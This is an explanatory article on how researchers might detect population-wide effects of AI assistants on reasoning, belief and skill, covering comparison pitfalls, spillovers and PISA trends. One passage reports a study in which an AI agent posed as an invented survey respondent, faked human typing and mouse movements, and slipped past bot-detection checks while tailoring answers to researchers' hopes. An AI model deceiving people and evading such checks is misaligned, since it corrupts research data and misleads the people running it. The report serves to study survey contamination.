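# Detecting population-wide harms from AI assistants when almost everyone is exposed

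## Why comparing users with non-users fails when almost everyone is exposed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Doubao are general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer whatever a person types. Most people first heard of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they now use them to look things up, write, study, work and get advice. Such widespread use could change what a whole population knows, how well it reasons or what it believes. The effect could be harmful, beneficial or negligible, and it is hard to tell which.

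Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness in populations, found a problem with comparing exposed and unexposed people decades before chatbots existed. The same problem affects the natural test for harm from assistants, which is to compare people who use them with people who don't. In that test, assistants look harmful if users reason worse and harmless if the two groups score alike.

Geoffrey Rose (1985) wrote in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that "the hardest cause to identify is the one that is universally present." His example was a country where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. A researcher who compared people with and without lung cancer there would find no difference in smoking. The two groups would differ in inherited susceptibility, so the researcher would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. That correctly explains why some smokers fell ill and others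 did not, but it misses smoking as the reason the country has so much lung cancer.

The same paper gives a real example, comparing the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same amount within each group, probably for much the same reasons, mainly genetic ones. But the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common there and absent among the nomads. A study confined to London could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still miss whatever had raised it in nearly all of them. Rose also used the example of Scottish tap water. All of Scotland's tap water is soft, and local death rates from heart disease there had no visible relation to how soft it was. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, softness and heart disease death rates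 were clearly correlated (0.67 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match).

A cause can therefore account for nearly all cases of a disease while explaining very little about which people get it. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), a commentary on the paper, gives figures from a long-running study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers never die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

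Researchers detected the harm from smoking by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Rose thought this worked because the populations they studied happened to contain about equal numbers of each. Whether AI assistants today are more like cigarettes in those studies or like soft water in Scotland, which almost everyone drank, depends on the population studied and on what counts as exposure.

### How many people use assistants

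Use here means a person's own use of an assistant. Exposure is wider, and takes in the effects of other people's use as well.

Many American adults use AI chatbots, but use is far from universal. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 51% do not use chatbots at all, while 24% use them every day. A March poll by Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI found that half had used an AI service in the past week. The survey firm SSRS (2026) reported that weekly use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. Each wave had about a thousand respondents, according to the trade site PPC Land (2026), which puts the sampling error on the change at roughly 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise. The level of use is harder to establish. In February, Pew found 49% of adults using chatbots at all, while SSRS found 52% using them weekly.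 Differences in wording and sampling presumably explain the discrepancy, so even the estimated size of the non-user group depends on the survey.

In 2025, a third of people in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share was 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Worldwide, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language DoNews item that cites Bloomberg.

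AI use is much more common among students. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a December 2025 poll of 1,054 British undergraduates, found that 95% used AI in some way, up from 66% in the 2024 edition, and 94% used it for assessed work. The 95% is a generous count because it includes writing aids such as Grammarly and automatic captions, but 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept for an assignment. In *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026), 84% of students at one American university said they used generative AI at least weekly. Other surveys found lower use. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of respondents at that American college had never used it that school year. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork,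 survey finds* (2026) reported that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 46% of 15-year-olds use one at least weekly to help them learn.

So it is fair to say that almost all British undergraduates use AI assistants themselves, but not that almost all American adults do. In both groups, "almost everyone" describes exposure better than use. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across AI-written summaries in search results at least sometimes, and many of them must be people who tell pollsters that they do not use chatbots.

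### Four ways the comparison goes wrong

**Too few non-users remain.** If 5% of students abstain, a survey the size of the British one contains about 53 abstainers and 1,001 users. Comparing these groups gives a margin of error of about ±0.28 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. An even split of the same sample would give ±0.12 SD. Having so many users barely helps because the small number of abstainers limits precision, making the comparison about as precise as one between two groups of 100. It could therefore miss an effect of 0.25 SD, which is a respectable size in education research.

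When there are few non-users, even a little misreporting can also contaminate the comparison group. Suppose that 5% of students truly never use an assistant, and that 3% of users say they never do, perhaps because they fear being accused of cheating. More than a third of the students who say they are non-users would then actually be users.

The scarcity of non-users is the least serious of the four problems. It does not yet arise among American adults, about half of whom do not use AI assistants. Where it does arise, a bigger sample solves it, though not the other three problems. The PISA tests, which the OECD runs in schools around the world, reached more than 760,000 students in 2025, so even if only 5% were non-users, there would be about 38,000 of them.

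**The non-users who remain are unusual.** Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. A study comparing the memory of users and non-users across all adults would therefore mostly be comparing the young with the old. Researchers can address this by comparing people of the same age, but attitudes are harder to match. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. People who avoid chatbots because chatbots make mistakes may well be people who check claims in general. If non-users then turn out to be better at spotting falsehoods, the difference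 may be due more to who avoids chatbots than to what chatbots do to people.

Statisticians call this selection, meaning a difference between users and non-users that existed before any use. Its direction varies, which makes it harder to manage. At St. Olaf College, nearly half of humanities students had never used AI that year, against about a fifth in the natural sciences and mathematics, so a writing test there might well favour non-users. In the British poll, Stephenson and Armstrong found that students from households in manual work or without work were less likely to generate text with AI than students from better-off households (51% against 59%). That difference would favour users on many tests.

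The makeup of the non-user group also changes as adoption spreads. In the British series, the share of people using no AI fell from 34% to 8% and then to 5% over two years. Many in the first group presumably hadn't tried it yet, whereas those in the latest group are more likely to be avoiding it deliberately. This change alone could widen the gap between users and non-users every year, even if assistants had no effect on anyone. Rose similarly warned that when exposure is uniform, the usual studies identify only markers of susceptibility, meaning traits of people who were already more prone to harm.

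**Other people's use of AI affects non-users too.** Nearly two-thirds of British undergraduates told Stephenson and Armstrong that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. When a university replaces essays with supervised exams, students who don't use AI have to take them too. Some students were anxious about being falsely accused of cheating, which can happen to a student who has never used AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. Their coworkers read the resulting emails and reports, and have to keep up with whatever pace of work becomes normal. At home, over half of American adults said in June 2025 that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Non-users also read AI-written text on the web, as everyone else does.

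None of these figures proves that the contact changes anyone, and some of the influence may well be good, as when a colleague's clearer report helps the people who have to read it. The difficulty is that any effect that is the same size in users and non-users, however large, disappears when a researcher subtracts one group's score from the other's. Marmot gives the parallel of a village with a dirty water supply. Comparing children within the village might show that those whose families boil the water fall ill less often, but the effect of the supply itself shows up only when someone compares the village with one where the water is clean.

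**Some changes exist only at the level of the group.** Suppose that, among both users and non-users, half the people rate a tax at 20 out of 100 and the other half rate it at 80. Conversations with assistants then move the users to 40 and 60. Both groups still average 50, so comparing averages misses the change, even though the gap between the users' views has shrunk by two-thirds. Comparing the spread of opinion in each group would reveal it, but only while the non-users stay at 20 and 80. Once non-users have read the users' posts and argued with them, they may move towards the middle too, and then the spreads also match. Views across the society have become less varied, but this can't be measured in any one individual.

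Evidence on whether assistants make people more alike is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 210 American undergraduates to study a new topic and write an essay on it with or without access to AI. The essays written with access were no more alike than the others. They contrast this with earlier workplace research, in which writing did converge. The students mostly asked for explanations, and only 16% used AI to draft answers, which may be why their essays stayed varied. A 35-minute exercise is also too short to capture the slower convergence that comes from people reading each other's AI-influenced writing for years.

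### Direct, spillover and overall effects

These problems are easier to keep apart with some definitions. The direct effect is what a person's own use does to that person, with everyone else's use held fixed. The spillover effect is what other people's use does to a person, whether or not that person uses an assistant. The overall effect is the difference between the population as it is and as it would have been without assistants. If spillovers hit users and non-users equally, then everyone bears the spillover effect and the users bear the direct effect on top of it:

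overall effect = (share of people who use assistants × direct effect) + spillover effect

A user/non-user comparison measures something else:

gap between users and non-users = direct effect + selection

Here selection means how far ahead of non-users the users started, which is negative if they started behind. The spillover effect does not appear in the second equation.

Suppose that 90% of a population use assistants, that using one lowers a person's score on a reasoning test by 4 points, and that other people's use lowers everyone's score by 3 points. The overall effect on the population's average score is 0.9 × (−4) + (−3) = −6.6 points. The difference a researcher finds between users and non-users also depends on how the two groups scored before assistants arrived, as the table shows for a population that averaged 70 at that time.

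| Starting position | Users, before → now | Non-users, before → now | Gap now | Change in population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equal | 70 → 63 | 70 → 67 | Users 4 behind | −6.6 |
| Non-users 5 ahead | 69.5 → 62.5 | 74.5 → 71.5 | Users 9 behind | −6.6 |
| Non-users 4 behind | 70.4 → 63.4 | 66.4 → 63.4 | None | −6.6 |

The loss is the same in every row, but the gap between users and non-users is 4, 9 or 0 points. In the last row, even a competent researcher with a huge sample would report that assistants make no difference. The first row has no selection, but its gap is still the wrong answer for the population because it includes only the direct effect of 4 points and leaves out the 3 points that everyone lost.

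The comparison can also suggest harm where there is none. If assistants had no effect but non-users had started 5 points ahead, users would still score 5 points lower. The comparison can also get the direction of a real effect wrong. Suppose using an assistant raises a person's own score by 2 points, while other people's use lowers everyone's score by 3. If both groups started equal, users would score 2 points higher than non-users, which looks like a benefit, even though the population's average score had fallen by 1.2 points. If both effects were reversed, users would look worse off even though the average had risen.

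The equations are a simplification. Spillovers may affect users and non-users differently, and may hit non-users harder if, for instance, employers come to expect an output that only users can manage. The direct effect may also depend on how many others use assistants. The first student in a class to get one, for example, may gain an advantage that the thirtieth does not. Even so, a good estimate of the direct effect is not an estimate of the overall effect. Contractor and Reyes make a related point about their own study, in which AI access raised students' scores by 0.25 SD on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. They say this does not imply that widespread adoption will improve learning, because students also use AI for many other tasks, and in some of those it may replace the effort that learning requires.

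### Comparing heavy users with light users

When there are too few non-users, researchers tend to compare people by how much they use the product. Even in a country where everyone smoked, some people would smoke ten cigarettes a day and others forty, and a study could find that the heavier smokers died sooner. Use of AI assistants also varies widely. In the February survey by the Pew Research Center, 25% of American adults used chatbots several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Both ends of that range contain enough people for a precise comparison.

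How much of the direct effect researchers can recover by comparing light and heavy users depends on how harm or benefit grows with use. If each extra hour has the same effect, they can measure the slope between the two groups and extend the line down to zero use. If most of the effect comes from the first small amount of use, the slope between the groups will be nearly flat, and the extended line will underestimate the effect. In the example above, a light user might lose 3 of the 4 points and a heavy user all 4. The comparison would then show a loss of 1 point, and the data would contain no sign of the other 3. The comparison would also treat all hours of use as equal, although PISA's 2025 results suggest that what students use AI for matters as much as how often they use it.

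Comparing heavy users with light users does not remove selection bias. At St. Olaf College, frequent users were more likely to be first-generation students, international students or seniors. Some people use an assistant heavily because they are struggling and others because they are ambitious, and test scores from a single point in time cannot separate the effects of use from its causes. The spillover effect is also no easier to detect, since light users share classrooms and offices with heavy users and read the same web. In the worked example, a researcher who measured the direct effect exactly would still miss 3 of the 6.6 points lost.

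### What can stand in for a world without assistants

Measuring harm from AI assistants requires an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened without the exposure, which nobody ever observes. A user/non-user comparison uses today's non-users as a substitute, but they are a poor one because they are unusual people who live in the same changed world as everyone else. Rose advised looking for the causes of common illnesses in differences between populations, or in changes within one population over time. Most of the methods researchers now have for studying assistants follow that advice in some form. Each substitutes something observable for the counterfactual, and how far to trust a result depends mostly on how good the substitute is.

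| Method | What stands in for the world without assistants |
|---|---|
| Baselines from before assistants spread | The same population's results up to late 2022, with any earlier trend carried forward |
| Staggered rollouts | Groups that have not gained access yet, over the same months |
| Regional differences | Regions or countries where access did not change over the same period |
| Adoption dates | The same people before they started, and people who started later |
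| Comparisons between tasks | Results on tasks that assistants cannot do |
| Group averages | Schools, regions or countries where fewer people use assistants |
| Randomised access | People, or whole groups, whom a lottery left without access |

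## Choosing what to measure before looking for harm

To test the claim that AI is harming people's thinking, researchers first need to specify a population, an outcome, a period, a counterfactual and the smallest change that would matter. The table lists these for one claim about cognition, one about belief and one about skill.

| | Cognition | Belief | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 15-year-olds in England | Adults in one country | Programmers at one large company |
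| Outcome | Average PISA reading score | Average share of ten false statements that people accept | Share of planted bugs found in a supervised test without AI |
| Period | 2022 to 2025 | 2022 to 2027 | The year after the company provides an assistant |
| Counterfactual | The score that the earlier trend predicts | The share that surveys up to late 2022 predict | The change over the same year in offices that get the assistant later |
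| Benefit | More than 5 points higher | More than 2 percentage points lower | More than 5 percentage points higher |
| No change | Within 5 points either way | Within 2 percentage points either way | Within 5 percentage points either way |
| Harm | More than 5 points lower | More than 2 percentage points higher | More than 5 percentage points lower |

The thresholds are judgements. Five PISA points is about a quarter of what 15-year-olds typically gain in a year of schooling, which the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts at roughly 20 points. Researchers should set the threshold before they see any data, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick one that the result exceeds.

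A finding of no change needs evidence too. Suppose the best estimate for English pupils is a loss of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 11 to a gain of 7. This result is inconclusive. It is not statistically significant, but losses and gains of more than 5 points both remain plausible, so it doesn't show that reading held steady. Only an interval entirely between −5 and +5 would support "no change".

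Researchers also have to decide whether to let people use an assistant during the test. The programmers in the table might find fewer bugs on their own than they used to, but more with an assistant than they ever found without one. The loss matters if they sometimes have to work unaided or check the assistant's output, while the gain benefits everyone who uses the software. A study has to measure both to show whether the company is better off.

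### How assistants corrupt the outcomes themselves

In 2021, a homework essay mostly measured what the student could write, but now it measures the student and an assistant together, in unknown proportions. In the British poll of December 2025, 94% of undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, so rising coursework marks could mean that students are learning more, the same or less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that results on supervised and unsupervised tests on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, moved in opposite directions after ChatGPT's release.

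Online surveys have a similar problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys while posing as an invented person. It kept its answers consistent and imitated human mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it.

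This shows that contamination is possible, but not how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that taking a survey is much easier for an agent than maintaining a fake identity on a platform that tracks participants over time. Two of them disclose that they have worked for or advised Prolific, a large survey platform. Their distinction is still useful, because three cases need separate estimates: a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that a person sends to a survey, and an agent that runs its own account.

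Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents depend heavily on the platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the detector. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates. Respondents failed their AI-detection tests 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, compared with about 2% for verified humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

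The best evidence on how often study participants get help from AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their study submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), by contrast, 34% of participants reported using AI on open-ended questions. Both findings can be true, since many people may get help occasionally.

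The size of this bias depends on the share of survey answers written by chatbots. If chatbot answers score 1.5 SD above the human average on a reasoning test, a 1% share raises the average by 0.015 SD, which is negligible. A 10% share raises it by 0.15 SD, enough to hide a real loss of that size. Surveys from before late 2022 contain no such answers, so the bias appears at the same time as the exposure. Contamination can also create false evidence of harm. If chatbots give more uniform answers than people do, opinion will seem to be narrowing even if nobody has changed their mind.

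Asking participants not to use AI is a weak defence. Xu and Malkin found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) that such requests had comparatively little effect, and that blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had reached a payment decision in studies that visibly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all of them.

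### What makes an outcome safe

Supervising a test helps prevent people from using AI to answer, keeping the questions the same makes results comparable over time, and knowing who the respondents are lets researchers check who took part. PISA does fairly well on all three. In England, 5,619 pupils at 183 schools took the 2025 tests. According to the UK government's national report, the reading and mathematics frameworks had not changed since 2022, but the science framework had, and it now includes judging the credibility of scientific information. A change in science scores may therefore partly reflect a change in what the test measures.

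Confirming that respondents are human doesn't tell researchers who they are. Researchers who draw a sample from a list of schools or addresses know whom they invited and can see who is missing. Westwood suggests returning to address-based samples for this kind of work, although they cost more than online panels. Even samples drawn from lists can fail when too few of those invited take part fully, as happened with American schools in PISA 2025. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that the OECD could not rule out bias in the US results or tell which way it probably ran.

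Supervising a test doesn't ensure that people try. According to the OECD, pupils in most countries reported putting less effort into PISA in 2025 than in 2022. Lower effort can reduce scores even when ability stays the same. But if assistants have made pupils less willing to persist with a dull text, lower effort is part of the effect of assistants, and adjusting for it will remove some of what the study is trying to measure.

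### Measuring exposure

Asking people is the cheapest way to measure use, but they under-report behaviour that might get them into trouble. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a general sample of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI on a study, 11% said yes. An indirect method that hides individual answers gave 14%. Among workers whose histories the researchers could see, 68% had done so. Those workers all used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the general sample. If weekly users in the general sample had used AI on a study at the same rate, and nobody else had, the overall rate would be 43% (0.63 × 68%). That is still far above the survey estimates, but the observed workers had completed an average of more than 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once.

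Account records give exact dates and don't rely on people's memories. But people may open an account without using it, and one company's records leave out everything they do elsewhere. Of the people who donated ChatGPT histories, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. Someone with no account may still use an assistant through an employer or a search engine, so the records can date that person's exposure too late or miss it entirely.

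Browsing panels record visits to many companies' sites. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used an American panel from 2022 and 2023 and counted people as adopters once they had visited a chatbot in three consecutive weeks. Only 2,041 of 74,940 active panellists qualified. The panel covered only desktop browsing, so someone who used ChatGPT every day but only on a phone would look like a non-user. The three-week rule also excludes people who tried a chatbot once or used it irregularly.

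Researchers can compare regions using figures from AI companies. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so errors in the adjustment can look like differences in use. Its US estimate is far below the 49% of American adults who told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots, and differences in age range and timing seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

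The Anthropic Economic Index instead divides each place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6. The index counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can raise a region's score. It also covers only one company's product, so it doesn't measure exposure in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude but many people use Doubao.

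All these measures concern each person's own use, so a study of spillovers needs another measure, such as the share of users in each person's school or workplace.

### When the average is the wrong target

Assistants may improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, while the ideas from people without it were all distinct. The student essays that Contractor and Reyes studied did not become more alike, so the effect probably depends on whether people take their ideas from the assistant or only ask it to explain things.

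To measure diversity, researchers usually score how similar each pair of texts is and average the scores. A hundred essays give 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each essay appears in 99 of them. An analysis that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. For opinions on a numerical scale, the spread of answers is a simpler measure, but detecting a change takes a large sample. If answers follow a bell curve, comparing two polls of 1,000 people each will reliably detect a drop of about 9% in the standard deviation, but will often miss smaller drops.

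Averages also hide rare, severe harms. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At today's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rate would mean 840,000 people a week. Yet if each of them lost one standard deviation (SD) of wellbeing, the average among users would fall by only 0.0007 SD, which no survey could detect.

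A national health register has a better chance because it counts cases. A country of 10 million people with 25 new diagnoses of psychosis per 100,000 people a year would record 2,500 cases annually. Chance alone would make the difference between two such years vary by about 71 cases (the square root of 2,500 + 2,500), so a researcher could reliably detect a rise of about 200 cases, or 8%. If half the population used ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI's rate would imply that about 3,500 people showed possible signs in any one week. The register would probably reveal an effect that added 200 diagnoses a year, but not one that added 35, equivalent to 1% of those 3,500 people.

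OpenAI's rate does not show how many cases, if any, ChatGPT caused, because some of these users were surely ill already. The register omits people who never seek care, and a count of first diagnoses omits relapses. Diagnoses could also rise because assistants persuade ill people to see a doctor sooner, which would be a benefit. To tell whether a rise came from harm or from earlier diagnosis, researchers would need to link health records to records of use, with consent.

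### The smallest effect a national test could detect

Before using a national test to look for harm, a researcher can calculate whether the test could detect an effect of plausible size. If there are no spillovers, the change in the national average is the effect on users multiplied by the share of people who use assistants. In OECD countries, 46% of 15-year-olds use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. If that use lowered each of their scores by 10 PISA points, or about 0.1 SD, the average would fall by 4.6 points.

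Two kinds of error can obscure such a fall. Sampling error arises because only some pupils take the test. If scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, a purely random sample of 5,619 pupils would give a standard error of 1.3 points. But pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so testing about 30 at each school gives less information than testing the same total number at random. A standard error of three points is a reasonable working figure for England.

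Linking error comes from placing different years' tests on one scale. PISA does this with repeated questions, and a different set would have given a slightly different result. A working figure of 2 points seems reasonable. As a rough check, the average fall of 3 points in science across 35 OECD countries was not significant, which implies a total standard error of at least 1.3 points, even though sampling error is small in such a large sample.

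The standard error of a change between two years combines the sampling error from each year with the linking error. For England it is √(3² + 3² + 2²) = 4.7 points. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true change must be about 2.8 times as large:

smallest detectable effect on users = 2.8 × standard error of the change ÷ share who use assistants

| | England | Average of 35 similar countries | Unlimited pupils |
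|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the change | 4.7 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Smallest detectable change in the average | 13 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Smallest detectable effect if 46% use assistants | 29 points | 13 points | 12 points |
| Smallest detectable effect if 95% use assistants | 14 points | 6 points | 6 points |

In England, the test could reliably detect a loss among users only if it reached 29 points, almost a year and a half of typical learning. It would miss the 10-point loss about five times out of six. Testing more pupils has limited benefit because linking error shifts all of a year's scores together.

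The same arithmetic can test a claim that AI caused a change. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, easily enough to detect. If weekly users' own use explained the whole fall, each of them would have had to lose about 30 points. That would be a very large effect, so anyone who blames assistants for the whole fall needs evidence of either such losses or substantial spillovers.

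England's results would therefore be too imprecise to test the cognition claim in the opening table. The claim's threshold is 5 points, but the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, too wide to establish "no change" or to detect most harms or benefits that would matter. A researcher could instead use the average of many countries, or compare how two groups of pupils changed on the same test. Linking error affects both groups in much the same way, so subtracting one change from the other removes most of it.

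## Comparing today with the years before AI assistants

The most direct stand-in for a population without AI assistants is the same population before it had them. This kind of comparison, called an interrupted time series, doesn't require a group of non-users, and it measures the overall effect, including spillovers.

### Projecting the earlier trend

A researcher fits a line to the measurements from before the exposure, extends the line past the date when the exposure began, and subtracts it from the later measurements. One equation does all of this:

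average at time t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T) + e

Here a is the starting level and b is the earlier trend, in points per year. T is the date when the exposure began, and D is 0 before T and 1 after it. The sudden jump at T is c, the change in slope is d, and e is random noise. The estimated effect at any later time t is c + d × (t − T). Suppose a test score had been falling by 1 point a year, then dropped by 2 points at once and went on falling by 3 points a year. Both c and d would be −2, and after three years the effect would be −2 + (−2 × 3) = −8 points.

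This comparison works only if the earlier trend would have continued without assistants and nothing else that affects the outcome changed at about the same time. Researchers also need to have measured the same thing in the same kind of sample throughout, and to know roughly when exposure began. Nobody can observe whether the trend would have continued, but researchers can pretend that exposure began in an earlier year, such as 2016, and rerun the analysis. If this produces an "effect" of assistants in 2016, the result for 2022 deserves little trust.

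### What PISA scores show

PISA is a natural place to try this because it has tested 15-year-olds since 2000, and its 2022 round provides a baseline from before assistants spread. Average scores in OECD countries changed as follows.

| | 2015 to 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | Whole decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −3 | −11 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | +2 | −15 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −2 | −2 | −3 | −7 |

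Anyone assembling such a table has to check that each figure covers the same countries. The OECD calculates its changes since 2022 for 35 countries, leaving out Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) gives an average reading score of 463 for those 35 countries in 2025. The average for all OECD members was 461, and Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) reports 466, apparently for a different set of countries. Subtracting these three averages from the 476 that the OECD published in 2022 gives falls of 13, 15 and 10 points, while the fall in matched countries was 14.

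The figures in the table are consistent except for a one-point difference in reading. Adding the OECD's published changes for 2015 to 2018 (−3 in reading and +2 in mathematics) to the later changes gives the totals it reports for the decade. The 11-point fall in reading comes from subtracting the latest fall from the 25 points lost since 2018, whereas the OECD's 2022 tables give a fall of 10.

Reading scores fell by 2.75 points a year between 2018 and 2022. At that pace, they would have fallen about 8 points over the next three years, but they fell 14, about 6 more than projected. Mathematics scores had been falling by 3.75 points a year, which projects to a loss of about 11 points, but they fell only 9, about 2 fewer than projected. A researcher who relied only on this comparison might report that assistants had harmed reading and slightly helped mathematics.

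But the years from 2018 to 2022 include the worst of the pandemic, and scores might not have kept falling that fast. The pandemic may have done all its lasting damage by 2022, after which the gentler trend of 2015 to 2018 would have resumed. A researcher could also fit one line to all three earlier rounds, and these methods give very different predictions.

| Assumed path without assistants | Unexplained change in reading | Unexplained change in mathematics |
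|---|---|---|
| The 2018 to 2022 decline continues | −6 | +2 |
| The 2015 to 2018 trend resumes from the 2022 level | −11 | −11 |
| One line through 2015, 2018 and 2022 continues | −9 | −5 |

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. An error in the 2022 average affects both the observed change since 2022 and the projected change, so projecting a trend magnifies it. Using the earlier working figure for 35 countries, a standard error of about 2.1 points for a change between two rounds, each entry in the table has a margin of roughly 5 or 6 points either way. The 6-point loss in reading is barely compatible with no effect, and the 11-point losses are not compatible with it. These margins don't include the larger uncertainty about which row of the table is right.

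Even the table's largest figure for the unexplained loss in reading may be too low. If pupils would have made up half of the extra ground they lost during the pandemic, the loss would be nearer 15 points. In science, all three projections leave only 1 or 2 points unexplained. If assistants had damaged reasoning in general, they should presumably have lowered science scores as well, but the change in the science test makes that comparison weaker than it looks.

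Adding earlier rounds wouldn't show which path is right. Reading scores peaked around 2012, so a trend line starting in 2000 would average a long rise with a long fall. Scores from older rounds are also harder to compare with today's. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) reports a linking error of about 4 points in reading between 2000 and 2018, twice the figure assumed here for neighbouring rounds.

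### What else changed

The country figures don't fit neatly with the pandemic, the obvious alternative explanation. If school closures were what mattered, Sweden should have done best, because its schools did not close, while those in Costa Rica and Colombia closed for about 20 weeks between February and June 2020. But according to the OECD, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden between 2022 and 2025, by 9 in Colombia, and not significantly in Costa Rica.

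Closures were only part of the pandemic, though. On average across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The students in the 2025 round were also about 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, three years younger than those in the 2022 round, so they may have missed a different stage of learning to read. PISA tests new students each time, so there is no reason to expect the pandemic to have affected each cohort in the same way.

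Better evidence suggests that the decline began before AI assistants. Schleicher compared PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test for children of about 9 or 10, and found that earlier PIRLS results had foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. Those PIRLS rounds took place in 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was available. The cohorts match only roughly, and a foreshadowed fall could still have become steeper later. Still, attributing the whole 14-point fall to assistants would leave the earlier decline among younger children unexplained.

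The kinds of question that students got wrong support the same conclusion. Between 2018 and 2022, before assistants appeared, success rates fell fastest on tasks that required students to work through a long text and evaluate it. People might take this pattern as a sign of AI's effects, since it is plausible that getting summaries on demand will erode that ability. But the pattern became less distinctive after assistants arrived. The OECD found that declines over the longer period from 2018 to 2025 were more uniform across types of task, though long texts still caused particular trouble.

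Phones and social media are harder to rule out. Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, noted that the share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social media has risen by almost 6 percentage points since 2022. Over the same three years, the share of students in schools with a phone ban rose from 34% to 49%, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026), and students in those schools were about 13% less likely to report digital distraction. The increase in social media use may have lowered scores, and the bans may have raised them. The trend in national average scores can't separate either effect from that of assistants.

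One finding does look like a break in trend after 2022. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged quarter of students and by only 4 among the least advantaged quarter. Schleicher puts the gap between the two groups at 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. These figures imply that the gap grew to about 93 points by 2022 and then shrank by 16.

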